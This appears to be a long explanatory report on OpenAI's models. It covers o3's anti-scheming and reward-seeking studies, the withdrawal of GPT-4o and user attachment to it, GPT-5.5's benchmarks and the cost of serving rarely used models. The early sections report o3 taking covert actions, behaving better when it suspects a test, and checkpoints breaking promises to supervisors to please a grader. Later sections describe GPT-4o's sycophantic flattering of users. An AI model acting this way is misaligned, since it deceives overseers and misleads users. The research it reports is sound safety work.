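In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the system card with a more encouraging result for detecting such behavior. It reported that a monitoring program that could read o3's chain of thought detected problems much better than one that could see only its actions. o3 was also very bad at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, with a success rate approaching 1% for long chains. This suggests that o3 would have struggled to disguise its reasoning on request, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning was always complete.

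### The price cut and o3-pro

OpenAI launched o3 in the API at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On 10 June 2025 it cut both prices by 80%, to $2 and $8, the same as GPT-4.1. It said that it had found more efficient ways to run the same model.

Summarizing a novel-length document, which cost $7.65 with GPT-4.5, now cost 21 cents with o3, down from $1.04, excluding reasoning tokens. A chain of thought of 5,000 tokens would add 4 cents. Developers could buy o3 for a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price about five weeks before GPT-4.5 left the API, which probably weakened the case for keeping the larger model.

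On the same day, OpenAI released o3-pro to ChatGPT's Pro subscribers and in the API. This version of o3 was designed to think longer and answer more reliably. It cost $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, ten times the new price of o3. The ordinary o3 stayed on ChatGPT's main menu for two more months, until GPT-5 replaced it and it became a legacy model.

### Training o3 not to act covertly

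In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen et al., 2025), which describes an attempt to train this kind of deception out of o3. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They mainly compared o3 with a copy of o3 that had received extra training, and did the same with o4-mini.

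The extra training used a method called deliberative alignment. The researchers wrote a short set of principles, such as taking no covert actions and reporting conflicts to people, and trained the models to reason about those principles before acting. They tested the models in 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

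The thirtyfold reduction is hard to interpret because the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the reasoning to add or remove such remarks and let the model continue. Adding them made covert actions less frequent, and removing them made covert actions more frequent. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models behaving well because they recognized a test. If so, the 0.4% rate would underestimate covert actions in real use, where nothing suggests a test, though it is unclear by how much.

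### Comparing stages of o3's training

Recognizing a test is one case of a more general habit of working out what a grader wants and supplying it. Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure that habit directly in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

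They studied four checkpoints rather than the o3 that customers had used. The checkpoints were copies of the model saved from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its capabilities, and they had no safety training. Schoen and colleagues had already used the earliest and latest checkpoints in the covert-action study.

A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, a researcher has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize the statement as a test and choose whichever answer it predicts the testers want.

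Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs by further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. Take the choice between single and double quotation marks in Python code, which makes no difference to what a program does. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double quotes. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

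`gap = R(grader single, users double) − R(grader double, users single)`

where R is the share of programs that mainly use single quotes. A model that ignores both groups has a gap of 0. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows users has a gap of −1. For most comparisons they replaced each rate R with its log-odds, `ln(R / (1 − R))`, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

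The documents had to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described the preferences of only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too, so the researchers couldn't tell whom the model was trying to please.

To check the method, they trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to each please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. A better check used a copy of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points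 in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

For each o3 checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies with different combinations of beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Results changed little across checkpoints in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

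Quotation marks are harmless, so they also tried honesty. They used a version of the promise test from before o3's release, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs for its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The checkpoints broke their promise at these rates:

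| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify figures in a report to regulators, gave the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished had hardly changed its behavior. Learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped it from lying. Plausibly, the late checkpoint had been acting all along as though only finishing the task counted, which is roughly what its training had rewarded. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership would treat a broken promise as a serious failure, but reasoned that the grader would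 be running tests on the code. It then made the promise and broke it.

This is good evidence that the reward-seeking grew during this training run, but much weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, since it comes from one run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on invented documents may also have had unintended effects on the models, and the researchers didn't compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

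The 87% also doesn't describe the o3 in ChatGPT, which had been through safety training. Apollo's tests before release show that some of the same behavior remained after that training, but not how much. Outsiders could run the promise test on the public o3 as long as it was available through the API. The early and late checkpoints have never been available outside such collaborations, so comparing them depends on OpenAI keeping the files.

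## How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, August 2025 to April 2026

GPT-4o, a fast conversational model that OpenAI released in May 2024, was the model most ChatGPT users knew. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was the default for 451 days, the longest run of any model after the original ChatGPT. OpenAI first withdrew it in August 2025, along with GPT-4.5 and o3, without warning. The company restored all three within days, and its promises about advance notice date from that week. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, after 15 days' notice, and did not reverse the decision.

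### The removal on 7 August 2025

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT subscribers chose from a menu of models with names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high, which gave little idea of what each was for. Many people never used the menu and, as Willison pointed out, stayed on GPT-4o and missed a year of progress. OpenAI meant GPT-5 to solve this by having ChatGPT automatically choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on each prompt.

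At the same time, OpenAI removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. It moved old conversations to what it considered the closest equivalent. Chats started with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 reopened in GPT-5, and chats started with o3 reopened in GPT-5 Thinking. Subscribers could select GPT-5 Thinking but couldn't go back to an older model.

The new system also malfunctioned on its first day. Altman said a problem with the switcher had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). Some of the first comparisons with GPT-4o therefore understated GPT-5's abilities.

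Many of the complaints were practical. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who had depended on one model for their work and suspected that the switcher was sending them to cheaper ones. Willison quotes a Reddit commenter who used GPT-4o for creative work and roleplay and wrote that "not all of us need a pro coding model".

Other people were grieving for GPT-4o. One wrote, in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, that it had helped them through anxiety and depression. When OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit, one participant said GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, Altman called this an evocative image and replied that OpenAI was working on something. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users responded to new models, found that GPT-5 had the worst reception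 of the OpenAI releases it covered.

### The return of GPT-4o and the promise of notice

On 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it before deciding how long to support it. By 12 August, it was in the model picker for all paid users. A new setting, "Show additional models", restored o3 and GPT-4.1 to paid users, but restored the costly GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers. Free users got none of the old models back.

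OpenAI also let users choose between automatic switching and fixed "Fast" and "Thinking" modes for GPT-5, Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry*. OpenAI had restored much of the model picker within a week of replacing it.

On 12 August Altman also said of GPT-4o, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge (*ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*) that OpenAI would tell people when and how it was going to retire GPT-4o, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans".

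Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. He was more ambivalent about emotional attachment. In a statement reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), he wrote that a small percentage of users could not clearly separate reality from fiction, and that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in people in a fragile state. But he also wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

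OpenAI soon limited subscribers' restored access to GPT-4o. In September 2025 it began routing some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model or GPT-5, regardless of which model the user had selected. Turley confirmed on 27 September that this could happen in the middle of a chat, according to Wu. Some subscribers had kept GPT-4o for emotional conversations, so they could lose it when they most wanted it.

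Over the following months, OpenAI gave these subscribers several reasons to think the model would stay. In an October livestream, Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it had harmed others, and he promised to keep it available to paying adults (The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*). That month he also announced a coming version of ChatGPT that could have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o (timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Later that year, OpenAI said it would end API access to GPT-4o in February 2026. A spokesperson stressed that the date did not apply to ChatGPT, where OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing the model (VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*).

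### Fifteen days

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and four other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February. In the notice, which is mostly about GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move their creative work and other uses elsewhere. It said it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

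OpenAI met part of Turley's commitment by telling people fifteen days ahead when and how it would withdraw the model. But fifteen days is hard to describe as "plenty of notice", and it was far short of the six months that OpenAI promises under its current policy for generally available models in the API.

Altman had said from the start that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed, so users had no guarantee of keeping it. But OpenAI later said that paying adults could keep the model and that it had no date for removing it. Subscribers who followed these statements got their first real warning on 29 January.

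The notice added that there were no changes to the API "at this time". GPT-4o did remain in the API, but OpenAI removed `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the name under which developers could use ChatGPT's version, on 17 February, four days after the retirement in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the newest fixed snapshot still available dates from November 2024, and that OpenAI never issued one for the later ChatGPT version.

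This mattered to people who were trying to replace GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some were using the API to build their own versions. *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (BBC News, 2026) describes a woman in Michigan who called her GPT-4o companion, Barry, her husband. She tried a newer model in ChatGPT and found it rude, so she built a separate platform and transferred their memories to it. She said the new Barry was not quite the same but was still with her.

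### How many people were the 0.1%?

OpenAI did not say how many people its percentage represented, and press estimates varied. Quiroz-Gutierrez arrived at about 100,000 by assuming 100 million daily users. BBC News got the same result by assuming 100 million weekly users, but OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the weekly figure at more than 900 million in late February. The Decoder said the total could be in the hundreds of thousands.

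The number of people who chose GPT-4o each day depends on whether OpenAI's 0.1% refers to weekly or daily users. It was about 900,000 if OpenAI meant weekly users, and lower if it meant daily users, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of daily users. A total of 100 million daily users would mean that only one weekly user in nine opened ChatGPT on a typical day, which seems low for a product many people use for work.

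The percentage also includes people who could not have chosen GPT-4o. After August 2025 it was available only on paid plans. OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, about 59 million in all, so more than nine in ten users had no access. The share among people with access is

`share with access = daily GPT-4o users / paying users`

which gives these results:

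| Users that the 0.1% refers to | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of 59 million paying users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate) | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 450 million (half of weekly users, for illustration) | 450,000 | 0.8% |
| 900 million (all weekly users) | 900,000 | 1.5% |

Even by the highest estimate, only a small minority of paying customers still used GPT-4o, so OpenAI was right that most people had moved on. But 1.5% is fifteen times the figure OpenAI published. A daily figure also undercounts occasional users, because someone who talked to GPT-4o only on Sundays would be counted on one day in seven.

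The number of users also doesn't measure how much they minded losing the model. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told BBC News that many people in this small minority probably had a big reason for staying with it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional matters. Yet of the 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 it identified on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum, at least 406, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement. Upset people are more likely to post, so this does not mean that a third of users were attached to GPT-4o. But it does show that a use that is rare in the usage data can still account for much of the distress when a company takes a model away.

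### What researchers found in the protests

People who wanted GPT-4o back gathered on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), the most careful study of the first protest, covers 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or a unique personality, about 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical uses, and 6% did both. Well over half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

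Lai also wanted to know why private disappointment had turned into a campaign about users' rights. Each post received a score from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, with 3 for words such as "forced" or "imposed". A program then searched the posts for the language of rights and consent, and separately for the language of grief and betrayal:

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Protest about rights | Protest about a lost relationship |
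|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only implicitly (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai suggests that OpenAI helped turn individual grievances into a collective protest by removing the model without offering any choice. That is plausible, but the last row is based on only 16 posts out of 31. It is also not very surprising that people who write about being forced to do something also write about their rights. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about subscribers in general.

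The proportion of attached users varies widely between samples. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts, mostly from X, from the first 48 hours after the removal. Attachment was the main subject of 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent sense of self in Japanese culture but did not test this, and different kinds of people may have been posting in each language. The English figure is also well above Lai's 27%, which is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as the share of GPT-4o users who were attached to it.

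Wu's study is much larger and covers both withdrawals. It includes 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way it talked, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could have two reasons. The checks on this coding are unfinished. One person and five models have recoded 200 posts for reasons, with moderate to good agreement, but nobody has yet checked the coding of people's demands.

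Protest posts peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance. There were more of them than in August, when OpenAI gave no notice, but by February the movement had had six months to organize.

All three of these studies began with the protest. Dai and colleagues started from the forum as a whole, with 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025, and looked for topics that had become more or less common. They described each topic's frequency with a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases:

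`frequency(t) = β + Σ γ_j × max(0, t − τ_j)`

Here β is the starting level, τ_j is the date of release j, and γ_j is the change in slope after that date. If a topic grows at the same steady rate before and after a release, γ_j is zero. The lines for posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and posts about emotional attachment to it began to climb soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove GPT-4o caused the change, because other things changed at the same time. But they show that someone monitoring the forum could have detected the rise by October 2024, ten months before OpenAI first tried to remove the model.

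### Attachment as a reason for a longer transition

A company can reduce the harm of removing a model by preparing the people who are attached to it. The most direct evidence is an experiment summarized in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026). People who were warned before an immersive interaction with an AI ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the warning helped strongly attached people most. Losing a companion of a year or more is a much bigger loss than the end of an experimental session, so the benefit may not be the same size for GPT-4o users.

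How the relationship ends seems to matter, as well as the warning users get. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of people with AI companions, found that users who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. Users who believed a change was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. OpenAI may have encouraged such attempts by restoring GPT-4o in August after users protested, which made it reasonable for them to try again in February.

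Researchers and commentators have proposed several remedies. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Naito recommends gradual rollouts and a short period in which both models are available. Platformer argued in August 2025 that people deserve at least several months to switch models, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

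A longer notice period would have given people more time to say goodbye and move their work, but it would not have satisfied most of the protesters. In Wu's data, 42% of the posts that made a demand asked OpenAI to keep or restore GPT-4o, while 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice or a better replacement. Anthropic gave about two months' notice before it shut off some of its Claude 3 models in 2025, and around 200 people still attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco.

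### Attachment as a reason to retire the model

The other view is that people were attached to GPT-4o partly because of its sycophancy, a fault that led it to flatter users and endorse what they said whether or not it was true. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had trained updates to the model on users' choices between pairs of answers. This kind of training can make a model sycophantic because people often like answers that agree with them.

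In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o's sycophancy so obvious that OpenAI withdrew the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that OpenAI had released it because the users who tried it liked it, even though expert testers had warned that the model's behavior "felt slightly off". The Decoder reports that the earlier version, which OpenAI restored, was still sycophantic. Such a model could be dangerous for a user who was losing touch with reality. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions connected with chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o.

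OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in its January notice. But The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. After the announcement and shortly before the removal, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. BBC News counted at least nine lawsuits about GPT-4o in particular. The judge's ruling came too late to have prompted the decision. The lawsuits may have contributed to it, but none of these reports establishes that.

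Naito also argues that once many people regard a model as a companion, they will resist even changes that make it safer, so a company that waits will find it harder to act. On this view, the protests were a reason for OpenAI to have acted earlier, and giving in to them made the problem worse.

Much depends on whether the warmth that people valued can be separated from the behavior that harmed some of them. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tried to measure both. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a distressed or lonely user sends ten messages. Three models went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10:

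| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were too small to be statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognizing when someone was in danger, but somewhat more likely to give advice that they should have left to professionals. The gap in crisis recognition was much larger than average in one conversation, in which a child gradually reveals self-harm. GPT-4o's crisis recognition score was 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

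Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong to think the newer models had lost their empathy. The scores don't support so strong a conclusion. They come from a language model on their own platform, and no GPT-4o users took part. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5.2, which most people had moved to. Ten scripted messages can't reproduce the shared history that people said they missed, and all three models scored so close to the maximum for empathy that the test may not have detected differences between them. The result on recognizing a crisis is more useful, because it supports the view that keeping GPT-4o had a downside for vulnerable people.

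BBC News heard from 41 people who were mourning GPT-4o, and 12 of them said it helped with learning disabilities, autism or ADHD in a way that other chatbots could not. One woman with severe dyslexia used it to read labels in shops.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how much warning people get and the other about how long the model stays. OpenAI kept GPT-4o for six months after restoring it, but gave users an end date only 15 days before retiring it. Announcing the February date in October would have given users about four months to prepare, without keeping the model any longer. Even if OpenAI could not set a date until the replacements were good enough, it could have told subscribers that it intended to retire the model, instead of promising to keep it.

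### Custom GPTs until 3 April

Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user has set up with their own instructions and files. That was 64 days after the January notice, compared with 15 for individual subscribers. OpenAI did not explain the difference on its help page. A longer transition makes sense for an organization, which may have many employees relying on a custom GPT and will want to test it with a new model before switching. Individual subscribers had given much the same reason for wanting more time.

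The extension did not cover ordinary chats, which moved to newer models in February. ChatGPT's voice and image features stayed the same because they used related models that OpenAI was not retiring. After 3 April, customers could no longer use the GPT-4o text model on any ChatGPT plan.

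## GPT-5.5 and the reasons for dropping rarely used models, spring 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 20 days after it removed GPT-4o from the last ChatGPT plans that still included it. A faster version, GPT-5.5 Instant, became ChatGPT's default on 5 May. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 and o3, citing low use without explaining why low use is a problem. It is probably a problem because a model occupies expensive processors whether or not anyone is using it.

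### What each version of GPT-5.5 was for

ChatGPT's main menu offered three versions of GPT-5.5. Everyone could use Instant, including people on the free plan. Thinking, which OpenAI recommended for coding, research and work with long documents, required a paid plan. Pro was available only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. OpenAI usually means Thinking when it writes "GPT-5.5" alone.

GPT-5.4, the previous main model, was only seven weeks old when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, saw the short gap as a sign of fierce competition for business customers and of a move toward continuous, incremental updates. At that pace, a company that kept every main model for a year would be running seven or eight at once, compared with about two if it kept each for three months.

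OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.4 on several dozen tests, including these:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Multi-step work on a command line | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| GDPval | Professional tasks from 44 occupations | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a real computer | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Very hard questions from many disciplines | 39.8% | 41.4% |
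| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 73.3% | 85.0% |
| MRCR, longest setting | Finding details in texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 36.6% | 74.0% |

Most of the gains are a few points, as one would expect after seven weeks, but the score on very long texts doubled. OpenAI ran the tests at the highest reasoning effort in a research setting and warned that ChatGPT's output might differ slightly.

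GPT-5.5 cost developers $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. But it used about 40% fewer tokens on the tests run by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, so running the whole set cost only about 20% more.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant because it had never made a GPT-5.4 Instant. It found that the newer model made 52.5% fewer invented claims on questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. These percentages don't show how often either model was wrong, since a fall from 20% to 9.5% is a 52.5% reduction, and so is one from 2% to 0.95%. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored 81.2 on the 2025 AIME mathematics test, up from 65.4, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

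One example in OpenAI's announcement gives a fair picture of the progress from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. A user makes an algebra mistake in solving √(x + 7) = x − 1, gets x = 3, and uploads the work to ask whether it looks okay. Both models' replies wrongly approve the work at first, then show that 3 doesn't satisfy the original equation. GPT-5.3 Instant then wrongly concludes that there is no solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the mistake and gives the correct answer, (3 + √33)/2.

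### The style update and the end of canvas

OpenAI updated Instant's style on 28 May to make its answers easier to read, more natural in conversation and better paced when a user needed practical help. Its notes record five changes to the tone or style of the Instant models between 22 January and that day. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) pointed out that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can cause a backlash. Some people may have stayed with a legacy model simply because they expected it to keep writing the same way.

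OpenAI replaced the canvas side panel in its newest models with blocks of text and code inside the chat, which gave people another reason to keep using older models. Someone used to editing long documents in canvas might have picked an older model even if its answers were no better. OpenAI had to keep canvas working until it retired those models.

### How GPT-5.5 compares with GPT-4.5 and o3

Few tests cover all three models, because the tests that were hard in early 2025 had become too easy by 2026. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models from different periods by combining many tests into a single scale. The scores have no unit, but Epoch AI found that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

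| Model | Released | Index | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | 134.7–139.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 143.6 | 141.6–146.2 |

GPT-5.5 scores 11.6 points higher than o3, a gain equal to about ten months of progress at the recent rate. But GPT-5.5 Instant, the model most people used, scores lower than o3, though the intervals overlap slightly. o3 users who switched to Thinking got a much more capable model, but those who accepted the default probably got a weaker one.

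GPT-4.5 scores lower than both, and almost exactly the same as GPT-4.1. That supports OpenAI's claim from April 2025, when it offered developers GPT-4.1 as a much cheaper model with similar performance.

The gap looks far wider on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4.5 scored 0% when the test came out, according to Data Phoenix. ARC Prize measured 6.5% for o3 at high reasoning effort, compared with 85.0% for GPT-5.5. ARC Prize designed the puzzles to be hard for the models of early 2025, so the scores exaggerate the difference a user would notice in ordinary work.

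The nearest comparison for accuracy in real use is with an earlier GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from its GPT-5 evaluations, shows that 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. o3 also made slightly more correct claims per answer (7.7 against 7.2), so shorter or more cautious answers may explain some of the improvement, but that difference is too small to explain most of it.

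People liked GPT-4.5 mainly for its writing and conversation, which none of this measures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* recommended the new model for factual queries, web searches and well-specified requests, and a competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, for more open-ended requests. If that is right, GPT-5.5 was a better replacement for o3 than for GPT-4.5.

### Why a nearly idle model is expensive

A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the processors running it, called GPUs, use its weights to compute each token. The weights have to be in the GPUs' fast memory because loading them from disk each time would take far too long.

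At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes of GPU memory, so an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold two such models. If GPT-4.5 has 4 to 5 trillion parameters, as outside experts guessed, one copy would need 50 to 125 of these GPUs, depending on its exact size and whether OpenAI uses one or two bytes per parameter. The text of current conversations would also need some memory. Newer GPUs have more memory, so OpenAI may have used fewer.

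For reliable service, a company keeps at least one spare copy of a model so that one hardware failure doesn't take it offline. It keeps more if it needs to handle sudden peaks in demand.

Batching makes popular models cheap to run. Once a GPU has read a model's weights from memory, it can use them to advance many conversations by one token in little more GPU time than it takes to advance one. A popular model always has many conversations to combine, but a rarely used one may have only two or three. The GPU can't add requests for a different model to the batch because those need different weights.

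The cost of an answer is roughly

`cost per answer = GPUs reserved × hourly price per GPU / answers per hour`

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two models are the same size. Each copy needs 100 GPUs at $3 an hour and can produce up to 20,000 answers an hour. One model is busy and has 10% spare capacity, while the other has one working copy and one spare.

| | Busy model | Nearly idle model |
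|---|---|---|
| Answers per hour | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Copies | 55 | 2 |
| GPUs | 5,500 | 200 |
| Cost per hour | $16,500 | $600 |
| Cost per answer | 1.65 cents | $1.20 |

The nearly idle model uses 3.5% of the company's GPUs to provide 0.05% of the answers, so each of its answers costs about 73 times as much as one from the busy model, even though the models are identical. If the company retires it and gives its 200 GPUs to the busy model, those GPUs can produce 40,000 answers an hour instead of 500.

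*OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant and Retires GPT-4.5* (Löw, 2026) reported that the purpose of the retirement was to free computing capacity. This fits OpenAI's statement that it was retiring models with limited use to serve its newer ones better, but OpenAI did not mention processors in the notice. Löw's explanation is a reasonable inference, especially after Altman's remark in 2025 about how many GPUs GPT-4.5 used. It probably isn't inside knowledge, because the article gives the wrong release date for GPT-5.5 Instant.

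The argument is weaker for o3 because OpenAI was keeping it in the API and still had to run copies of it. If ChatGPT and the API share those copies, removing o3 from ChatGPT freed only the capacity that ChatGPT users took up. GPT-4.5 had no users outside ChatGPT, so retiring it could free every GPU it occupied.

### What Alibaba measured

OpenAI has not published how many GPUs its older models use, but Alibaba has published figures for its own cloud service. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 167.6 million requests to 779 models on Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's marketplace for AI models.

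The least popular 94.1% of the models received only 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Alibaba was reserving about 5,300 GPUs for about 2.3 million requests. If all the other GPUs were serving the popular models, a request to a rarely used model tied up about 16 times as much capacity as a request to a popular one.

An obvious remedy is to let several models share a GPU. If they all stay in its memory, though, only two or three of Alibaba's models fit. The company could instead load a model when a request arrives and replace it when the answer is finished. Xiang and colleagues show why this saves less than one might expect. The average number of models in the middle of an answer is

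`busy models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))`

where M is the number of models, λ is how many requests each receives per second, and T is how many seconds an answer takes. Take 100 models that each get a request about every 27 seconds and need 17 seconds to answer it. On average about 46 of them are busy at any moment, so the company still needs a GPU for roughly every two models.

Aegaeon, the researchers' system, switches models in the middle of an answer. A GPU generates part of one answer, moves that conversation's working data to the server's ordinary memory, then loads another model's weights and continues someone else's answer. The system can generate tokens in advance and release them at a steady rate, so customers may not notice the pause. The researchers aimed to deliver the first token within 10 seconds and another at least every tenth of a second after that.

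Switching models could take tens of seconds without special engineering. Xiang and colleagues cut the delay by up to 97%, to less than a second, partly by keeping weights in ordinary memory and restarting less of the software. In their experiments, one GPU could then serve up to seven models.

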